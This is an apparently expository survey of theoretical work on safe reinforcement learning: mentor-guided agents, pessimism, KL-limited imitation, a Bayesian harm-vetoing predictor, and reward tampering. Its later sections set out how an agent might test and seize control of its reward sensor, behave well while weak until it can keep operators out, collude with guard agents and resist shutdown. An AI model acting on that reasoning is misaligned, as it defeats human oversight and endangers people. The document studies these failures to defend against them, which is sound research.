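In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods need at least approximate realizability and a posterior the agent can compute. A finite list of hypotheses meets both conditions but is unrealistic for many problems. In their 2025 paper, they use no prior and allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

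What replaces the prior is an assumption about similarity that they call *local generalization*. States are points in an $n$-dimensional space, and if the mentor would take some action in state $s'$, that action must be nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in a nearby state $s$. For the way that actions change the state, this means

$$\left\| P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \right\|_{TV} \le L \, \|s - s'\|$$

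where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $P$ gives the distribution of the next state, and the left side is the largest difference that the borrowed action makes to the probability of any event. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also reasonable for a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.5 per millimetre, borrowing the decision changes the chance of any outcome by at most 5 percentage points.

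The agent learns only from what the mentor does, and never uses the rewards. The proof is a chain of reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one:

1. *From constant to occasional feedback.* If someone reveals the mentor's action after every step, predicting it is a problem with known solutions. Suppose that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite *Littlestone dimension* $d$ (a measure of how varied the policies in the class are). Then a standard algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes, however long it runs. The agent uses this algorithm but asks at random on only about $k$ of its $T$ steps and learns from those, which raises the bound on expected mistakes to $dT/k$.
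2. *From mistakes to nearly harmless mistakes.* The agent also records the mentor's action whenever it asks about an unfamiliar state. Before it follows a prediction, it looks for a recorded state within distance ε where the mentor took the same action, and asks for help if there is none. A wrong prediction is then still something the mentor did in a very similar state, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. Over the whole run, the mistakes add at most $L\varepsilon dT/k$.
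3. *From safety to reward.* The agent can fall behind the mentor by being in worse states, or by taking worse actions in the states it's in. Plaut and colleagues show that the two losses together are at most $T+1$ times the added risk from the previous step.

The added risk therefore has to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows. Setting $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ achieves this, and both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is sublinear. The regret compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap that the mentor avoids gets the full penalty.

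Some simple classes, such as "operate if the spot is larger than some cut-off", have infinite Littlestone dimension. For these, the theorem instead requires a finite VC dimension, which is another measure of variety and equals 1 for cut-offs. It also requires that the environment cannot steer the agent into states too precisely.

The result shows that learning safely with a mentor's help is possible in principle, but the rates are very slow. Ignoring constant factors, an agent whose states have one dimension must run for 10⁸ steps before the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 1%. With ten dimensions, it must run for 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues attribute the slow rates to the number of questions needed to cover a space of many dimensions, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could help. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It relies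 on a perfect measure of how far a state is from familiar ones, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem in machine learning.

### The three constructions compared

| | Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mentor must know | Nothing, for the theorems; how to avoid disaster, if exploration is to be safe | Which actions are safe in every state, and enough to take a best one sometimes | Nothing, for the theorem; the agent will be about as safe as the mentor |
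| Environments covered | All computable ones | MDPs with finitely many states, from a finite list | MDPs with infinitely many states, if advice carries over between similar ones |
| Guarantee | Eventually at least the mentor's value, from wherever the agent is by then | Normalised regret against the best policy approaches zero as γ approaches 1 | Average regret against the mentor approaches zero as $T$ grows |
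| How often it asks | With a probability that approaches zero | About $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times in total | About $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times in $T$ steps |
| When it presses an untried button by itself | When its own beliefs favour pressing | When the mentor might press under every remaining hypothesis | When the mentor has pressed in a similar state |

Most of the difference in safety comes from how each agent uses the mentor, shown in the last row. Mentee uses the mentor as a source of experience and then trusts its own judgement, while the other two agents treat the mentor's behaviour as evidence of what is allowed. Mentee is the only one of the three that covers general environments, and the only one whose guarantee leaves out the losses from ruin.

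### Can a real mentor meet the assumptions?

#### Safe wherever the agent goes

Kosoy requires the mentor to be sane in every state, including states the mentor would almost never reach alone. The agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, but it can take many unlikely ones in a row. If the mentor takes each of ten particular actions with probability 0.1, it would perform the whole sequence one time in ten billion, while the agent might perform it every day. The agent could then hand control to the mentor in a situation that no human has faced. A surgeon who is safe in their own operations may not be safe when taking over halfway through one that a machine has been performing in an unfamiliar way. Having the agent explain its plans to the mentor as it acted might reduce this problem, but none of the three proofs covers such an agent.

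The assumption that a sane human mentor never takes a ruinous action is also strong. It means that such an action has zero probability under the true hypothesis. If the mentor takes one even once by accident, Bayes' rule eliminates the true hypothesis, and the agent may conclude that the action is safe. Plaut and colleagues' theorem tolerates errors better because it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, errors included.

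Bad advice can be worse than none if the agent trusts it. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of Thompson samplers that learned from a flawed expert. When the expert's errors were random, the advice at worst made no difference to regret. When the expert was adversarial and rarely gave the right answer, the agent had higher regret than one with no advice, because the expert led the agent to believe that the agent was in a different world.

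A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with an agent that is doing well. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. But they expect that in complex environments people will often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it's complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it's dangerous. Such a person would be safe when choosing actions themselves, but could approve a dangerous one if the agent proposed it. I think this is a good reason to let the mentor act, though it applies only while the mentor is in a familiar situation.

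#### Available in time

In all three models the mentor responds within the same time step. The theorems limit how many times the agent asks, but not how urgent the questions are. If a self-driving car deferred as often as Mentee did in the maze, a human would drive for about four minutes in every hour, at times nobody could schedule. The human would have to pay attention for the whole hour, so the car could save far less human time than the 6.7% deferral rate suggests.

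*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking. The agent learns only where it can be sure that an error won't be catastrophic. Its regret is sublinear when the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, but sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe, which it is for a program that can decline to read a difficult X-ray but not for a car at full speed on a motorway.

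#### Good enough to set the standard

An agent can have low regret against its mentor because the agent is good or because the mentor is poor. If the button is good but the mentor is too timid to press it, Plaut and colleagues' agent will settle for 0.9 forever and have no regret. It can't find out that it could do better, because it doesn't learn from rewards. Mentee can overtake its mentor, as it did in the maze. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even with a mediocre mentor, but only because Kosoy assumes that the mentor sometimes presses a good button, which rules out the timid mentor.

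Using several mentors raises the standard, because the agent is then compared with the best of them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove sublinear regret against this standard for an agent that hands over control when it expects its own plans to go badly. They also prove that the agent, when it pursues its own plans, won't cause any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has caused it. The most reckless mentor therefore matters too, because once any mentor has done something dangerous, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing it.

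## Making the agent pessimistic about untested situations

Unlike Mentee, Kosoy's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent won't press a ruinous button that the mentor always leaves alone, because they check what the mentor does in the same state or a similar one. They couldn't make that check in a general environment, where states may never repeat and the agent has no way to measure how similar two states are.

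Another approach is to make the agent expect the worst from anything new. For instance, if the agent thinks the trap might give a reward of −10 per step, pressing the button is worth 0.45 instead of 0.95. A pessimistic agent applies such a penalty to untested situations in general, including ones no designer thought of.

### Planning against the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the weight. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

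$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it kept. Suppose that three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and that the button is ruinous only in the second. Pressing has an expected reward of 0.93, so a Bayes-optimal agent with a safe option of 0.9 presses. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models. Pressing is then worth 0 in the worst case, and it takes the safe option. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first model and presses.

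Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a mentor. Before each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

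Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value is eventually at least the mentor's and that its probability of asking approaches zero. Mentee has the same two guarantees, but the pessimistic agent adds a guarantee about *unprecedented events*. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the next action, within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's class of models. Then

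$$P(\text{the agent itself is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of an environment that we can call the doomsday twin of the true environment μ. The proof has four steps:

1. The twin behaves exactly like μ until $E$ happens, and pays zero reward forever afterwards.
2. Until $E$ happens, μ and its twin predict the same things, so no observation can change the ratio between their weights.
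3. Bad luck can lower the weight of μ, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The same limit therefore applies to the twin for as long as $E$ hasn't happened.
4. The models that the agent discards hold less than $1-\beta$ of the weight in total. If the twin has more than that, the agent has kept it, and causing $E$ is worth zero in the worst case. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

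The doomsday twin resembles the obedience environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but the twin needs only a tiny weight because the agent plans for the worst model it keeps.

The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. They only have to choose a large enough β and a mentor who won't cause $E$. But β may have to be very close to 1. If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the weights of both the true environment and the twin.

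#### What the theorem leaves open

The performance results hold in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many questions it asks before then. Cohen and Hutter say they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

The safety theorem also covers only actions that the agent chooses itself. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. They prove that the pessimistic agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is, so it does better than its mentor. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is biased. $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the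 agent running. When β is close to 1, the agent is unlikely to choose the action that completes $E$, so one of the mentor's own flips usually completes it. An agent can therefore bring the history to a point where an ordinary action by the mentor causes something the mentor alone would probably have avoided.

It is also unclear whether one value of β can make the agent both safe and useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would outperform many human mentors, because people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. However, at β = 0.99 the safety bound guarantees nothing unless the doomsday twin has a prior weight above 1%, and a weight that large is implausible for any prior spread over a large class of environments.

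### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect without searching for the worst model. Their agent has a universal prior and maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior covers rewards from −L to 1, while the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With L = 99, every reward the agent receives falls in the top 1% of the range it considers possible. Once it has learned to expect such rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot, which is why Ebtekar and Cohen call the design "Golden Handcuffs".

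Suppose an untested plan has a probability $p$ of leading to a reward of −L forever, and otherwise gives the maximum reward of 1. Its value is $1 - (L+1)p$. With L = 99, an agent that can get 0.9 from a familiar option will reject the plan if $p$ is above one in a thousand.

Sometimes every option looks bad. The agent therefore hands control to a mentor in two cases:

- *For safety*, whenever the value of its best policy is −1 or less. A mentor acts for one step, and the agent then checks again. With L = 99, this happens at the latest when even the best policy has a 2% chance of −L forever.
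- *For exploration*, at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$. The agent picks one of its mentors by lot and lets it act for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

The exploratory handovers become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, the formulas imply that mentors control about 70% of the steps around the millionth, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. With γ = 0.9, they control about 19% around the millionth.

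In return, the agent has a guaranteed rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks. Ebtekar and Cohen count the steps on which the agent's value is at least ε below that of the best mentor, leaving out mentors that it almost never picks. The expected number of such steps in the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so for small ε their expected share of all steps goes to zero. As with Mentee, this comparison ignores damage that the agent has already done, which the safety result is meant to rule out.

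#### Stopping complexity

The safety result depends on a measure of novelty called *stopping complexity*. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at that moment, without reading any further.

"Halt when the alarm first rings" is a short program, so the moment of the first ring has a low stopping complexity and counts as novel. The thousandth ring needs up to about 17 bits more, because the program also has to contain the number 1,000. At an uneventful moment, nothing happens that the program could use as a signal to halt, so it may have to count steps, which takes at least 20 bits for a typical step around the millionth.

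A moment can also be novel in this sense when nothing unusual is happening. "Halt at step $2^{40}$" is a short program too, so if L is large enough, the agent will hand over control at that step only because a short program can specify it.

Ebtekar and Cohen regard low stopping complexity as a sign of Knightian uncertainty, which other theorists handle by planning against the worst of several priors. Their own agent needs only one prior, because the universal prior already assigns probability to disaster at novel moments.

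#### Why the possibility of disaster keeps its weight

The universal prior covers every program, including programs with two parts. The first part simulates an environment that fits the history so far. The second part is a stopping program that reads the history. Once it halts, the reward is −L forever.

Take the stopping program for the first ring of the alarm. Until the alarm rings, the combined program predicts exactly what its first part predicts, so the agent's observations can't count against it. When the alarm rings, programs of this kind still hold at least about $2^{-n}$ of the agent's belief, where $n$ is the length of the stopping program plus a fixed number of bits for joining the two parts. The value of the agent's best policy is then at most

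$$1 - (L+1)\,2^{-n}$$

If $n$ is 20, the weight on disaster is about one in a million. With an $L$ of about 2.1 million, this weight lowers the value to −1, and a mentor takes over.

The agent also evaluates the moment just after each action it is considering. If the action would make the alarm ring for the first time, its value is −1 or less, so the agent never chooses it while it is in control itself. In general, if $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$, and

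$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $E$, then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the agent's own policy can't cause $E$ until it has already happened at least 36 times.

This result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in two ways. It holds with certainty, and L doesn't have to grow with the complexity of the true environment. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses the twin of one particular environment, and the twin gets little weight if that environment is complex. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof adds up the two-part programs for every environment that fits the history, so the agent assigns a fixed share of its total belief to disaster however complex the true environment is.

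#### What the protection costs

L doubles with each additional bit needed to recognise the event. A large L also makes the agent hand over control more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety overrides over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The number is finite because the agent keeps seeing rewards of 0 or more and grows confident that the *near* future will be similar. Its confidence that no reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, but discounting makes the distant future matter little.

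L also affects how soon the performance guarantee becomes useful. Ebtekar and Cohen first bound the sum of the squared gaps between the agent's value and the best mentor's, and one term of this bound is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. Each gap is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$, and the bound is informative only if $T$ is greater than $216(L+1)^6$. Each additional bit therefore multiplies this minimum by 64.

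The table shows the costs for γ = 0.99 and a true environment with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$.

| K(E) + C | Smallest L | Bound on safety overrides | Steps before the performance bound can be informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 7.1 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 bits | 1.0 million | 7.3 billion | 2.9 × 10³⁸ |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 7.4 trillion | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ |

These are upper bounds, so a real agent might learn much faster and need far fewer overrides. But thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. A program that recognises a serious accident from camera images would probably be thousands of bits long, and L would then have hundreds of digits. A programming language with the right concepts built in would make the program shorter, but to choose one, the designers would have to know in advance which kinds of events matter. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar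 problem. Under a prior based on program length, each additional bit halves the twin's weight, so $1-\beta$ has to halve as well.

Ebtekar and Cohen name further limits. Nobody can compute the agent's policy. The agent is cautious about good novelty as well as bad, so it can't achieve results that require superhuman performance beyond its mentors' abilities. Like Kosoy's mentor, the mentors must be safe wherever they take over.

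The last problem is that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints. A mentor could then override the original agent but might be unable to stop the successor. In principle, the safety result could cover the event "the agent builds an unrestrained successor". But a successor could be almost any program, running on almost any machine, so a program that recognises every case may be very long.

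### Staying close to a human policy

Designers can limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from a trusted human's, instead of making the agent pessimistic about new situations. They usually measure the difference by the *KL divergence*, which is how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that they came from the agent and not the human. If the agent always does something that the human does one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the human would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that other measures lack this property. For example, a limit on the total difference in probability could let the agent do the worst possible thing 1% of the time.

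However, the designers have only a predictive model of the human. Suppose that the human never presses a certain button, but the model gives pressing it a probability of 1% because its training data are too limited to rule this out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the human. Developers face the same problem when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning and penalise divergence from a base model trained to predict text. Cohen and colleagues described this as the standard method in 2024.

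They prove that a Bayesian model of the human can leave the agent almost unconstrained in new situations. For every hypothesis about the human, there is another in which the human behaves identically until some event $E$ and then switches to a policy that earns nearly maximal reward. Until $E$ happens, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, so the model still gives the switch some weight when $E$ first happens. The agent can then adopt the new policy, which adds to its KL divergence from the model only once. Over the agent's whole life, the added divergence is at most roughly the combined length of the programs that describe $E$, the reward function and the level of reward the agent is aiming for, where the last program also has to encode the probability of the history so far. If these programs total 20 bits, the bound is about 14 nats.

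The hypothetical human who changes after $E$ has the same structure as the doomsday twin but the opposite effect. A pessimistic agent holds back if it can't exclude a disaster after $E$, but if a model can't exclude strange behaviour after $E$, the agent is allowed to behave that way.

More data helps little, because the penalty doesn't depend on how many human actions the model has seen, except that simple events that have never happened become harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

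#### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a policy based on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The policy played a teacher chatting with a student, whose lines came from the unmodified base model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 from an automatic classifier that scored how positive the reply was. Over each episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the teacher could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

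The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and many replies fit into one episode when both sides stay silent. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence. Staying silent added little more, because the base model readily continues a simple pattern. The teacher allowed 20 nats of divergence also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

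Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher agent stayed within its 10-nat limit when compared with the model, but exceeded it when compared with the people whose text the model learned from.

This supports one part of the argument, that an optimiser can easily steer a predictive model into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to reproduce the predicted failure exactly. The experiment was small, with seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

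#### Imitating only what every plausible model allows

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the model of the human pessimistic. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the human gives. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as probable, itself included. Suppose that there are two plausible hypotheses:

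| | Press the button | Leave it alone | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0% | 100% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 2% | 98% | – |
| Pessimistic model | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 98%, and the remaining 2% is the probability of asking for help. An agent with a finite limit on its divergence from this model can't press the button.

As long as the true hypothesis about the human is plausible, the pessimistic model never assigns an action a higher probability than the human does. Any limit on divergence from the model is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the human. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, both results hold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability of asking for help falls to zero fast enough that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

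Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic model efficiently. One could instead train several models and take the lowest probability, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the models cover all the important hypotheses. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass humans.

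### A Bayesian predictor with a veto

The same kind of caution can be useful outside the agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a predictor that doesn't pursue any reward. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a threshold. This check can be applied to any kind of agent without redesigning how it plans.

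Averaging over all theories could underestimate the danger, because the true theory may be in the minority. The predictor therefore uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, with "plausible" defined as for the pessimistic imitator. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. Bengio and colleagues have a second method for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory for which posterior weight times probability of harm is highest, and after enough data this theory's estimate is also at least the true probability. But they don't say how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts doesn't produce data of this kind.

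They tested the predictors on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if any single reward is too high, as a model of situations in which profit conflicts with safety. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each for every setting.

When α was close to 0, the predictor vetoed almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it vetoed few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a predictor that averaged over all theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, which is presumably in the range where the predictor vetoes nearly everything and the agent gets little reward. Pessimism without the guarantee had no clear advantage over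 averaging in this test.

The threshold needs care as well, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. The predictor would also have to estimate its beliefs with a neural network, because calculating them exactly is infeasible for realistic theories. An agent under strong pressure to get its actions approved might then learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The proofs assume exact probabilities, so they don't rule out this failure.

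A further problem arises if the predictor learns what harm is from a record of past harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the record will *show* harm. While the record is accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the predictor keeps both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts interference with the record as harm, the predictor can veto the first attempt to interfere. But if an attempt succeeds, the false record becomes part of the data, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the second theory.

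## What the agent infers about the source of its reward

An agent that learns from reward may confuse the reward with what it is meant to measure. Its designers want the reward to reflect something in the world, such as a clean room or a cured patient, but the agent receives only a number from a sensor, a program or a person at a keyboard. *Reward tampering* means raising this number by interfering with the process that produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains to increase "reward" directly.

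An agent that maximises the reward signal it receives will tamper with that signal if it knows it can and expects to get away with it. Whether the agent discovers that it can tamper depends on its beliefs about where reward comes from and on how much reward it would give up to test them.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI that have access to a *delusion box*. Everything the agent would observe passes through the box first. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which can replace the incoming observation and reward with anything. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists. They then argue, mostly informally, about what four kinds of agent would do with the box.

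The *reinforcement learner* sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. If it thinks the box exists with probability $P$, this is worth at least $P$ per step. Suppose that the agent earns $\bar r$ per step without the box. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work would pay the maximum in a world with no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

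$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

which is 83% if honest work pays 0.8.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If three faked observations from the box are enough and the real work takes ten steps, faking is worth 128 times as much as working. A chance above 1 in 128 that the box exists, by the agent's own estimate, is therefore enough for the agent to use it.

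The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility for each observation that it predicts correctly. It sets the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to use the box to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement learner replaces only its reward, so it can still observe and plan, and could respond if anyone tried to take the box away.

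The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, counted by their prior weight. If all the remaining candidates contain a delusion box, setting the box to output zeros rules none of them out, because the agent knows in advance what it will see. Real observations can eventually reduce the candidates to one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal agent of this kind won't consistently use the box, although their argument doesn't exclude occasional use.

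Knowledge-seeking has been recommended as perhaps the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes such an agent as completely autonomous, with no need for a teacher. This also means nobody can use rewards to direct it to a task. It would avoid traps that stop it from learning, but it has no reason to avoid an experiment that harms people if the result would be informative.

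### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Ring and Orseau's agent starts out believing that the delusion box exists. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an advanced agent would probably discover by itself that it can control its reward.

Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in an article for The Decoder. They imagine a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the screen, and the agent's reward is the number that the camera records. They assume that we have a perfect measure of what we want, to show that a problem remains even then.

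The agent can explain its past rewards by the *world hypothesis*, that the reward is the number on the screen, or by the *sensor hypothesis*, that it is the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the screen and the camera, both hypotheses have predicted every reward equally well. The ratio between their weights therefore remains at its prior value, as it does for the true environment and its doomsday twin.

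To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent has to create a situation in which they predict different rewards, because more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. It could hold a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1 whatever the screen showed, which would refute the world hypothesis. From then on, the agent would maximise the number that the camera records.

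In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the full argument:

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.* Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early on what each game rewards.
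2. *The agent plans rationally under uncertainty.* It runs a test if the information is worth more than the test costs.
3. *The agent's prior doesn't strongly favour the world hypothesis.*
4. *Testing is cheap* compared with the reward at stake.
5. *Lasting control over the reward is possible* for an agent with enough ways to act on the world.
6. *A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest*, if winning is possible at all.

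Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and then prefers tampering. If assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, tampering leads to a conflict with people. Assumption 3 addresses the problem that the dogmatic priors revealed.

### When the test is worth its cost

Suppose that honest work pays 0.8 per step and that, under the sensor hypothesis, tampering pays 1 per step. If the sensor hypothesis is false, the agent earns 0 on the step it spends on the test and then goes back to honest work. Let $p$ be the probability of the sensor hypothesis and $n$ the number of steps left. Never testing is worth $0.8n$. Testing first is worth

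$$p\,n + (1-p) \times 0.8\,(n-1)$$

which is more than $0.8n$ exactly when $p > 4/(n+4)$. With 100 steps left and $p$ = 0.1, testing is worth 81.28 and honest work 80.

The table shows how probable the sensor hypothesis has to be before a test pays:

| Steps left | If honest work pays 0.8 | If honest work pays 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0098 |
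| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |

As with the unknown lever, the agent gives up some reward once to get information it can use for the rest of its horizon. An agent that plans far enough ahead will test even a sensor hypothesis it considers very unlikely. A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold for testing, but a long enough horizon still makes the test worthwhile unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

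These thresholds are far below Ring and Orseau's 83%. Their figure is only an upper limit on how confident the agent needs to be, because they compared using the box with the best the agent could hope for in a world without one. An agent that can try tampering once and then return to honest work needs much less confidence.

### From tampering to keeping people out

The calculation holds only if nobody reacts. If the operators notice the sheet of paper and switch the agent off ten steps later, the agent earns 10 in total instead of 80. Cohen also says in the interview that visible tampering is a poor way for an agent to get long-term reward if it can't prevent people from intervening.

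An agent that understands this could work honestly until it has a chance to put the camera permanently out of human reach. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, and failure gives 0. The attempt is then better than honest work only if its chance of success is above 80%, however long the horizon. A weak agent would therefore behave well, and the operators would learn little from this about what it would do with better odds. The threshold falls if honest work has a limited future. If the agent expects the operators to replace it halfway through its horizon, honest work yields an average of only 0.4 per step, and a 40% chance of success is enough.

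Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent in control of the camera would keep trying to make its reward more secure, because asteroids, cosmic rays or people could still damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce these risks a little. Suppose the agent could lower the chance of losing a million steps' reward, at one unit per step, from one in a million to one in ten million. This would raise its expected reward by 0.9 units, so the agent would do it if it had to give up less reward than that. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to save energy only if using it would lower future reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that we would be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth.

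Cohen argues against relying on other advanced agents as guards, because guards trained on reward would also tamper if they could. The most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and he sees no reason for the guards to refuse.

#### What the power-seeking theorems add

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a related conclusion by a different route in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, or right to a junction where it can choose among three. If someone assigns four different rewards to the four final states at random, a patient agent that knows the rewards goes right three times out of four, because that is how often the best reward is there. The general theorems cover every way of reassigning a given set of rewards to the states of an MDP. If the options after one choice include a copy of all the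 options after another, plus more, then the first choice is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second.

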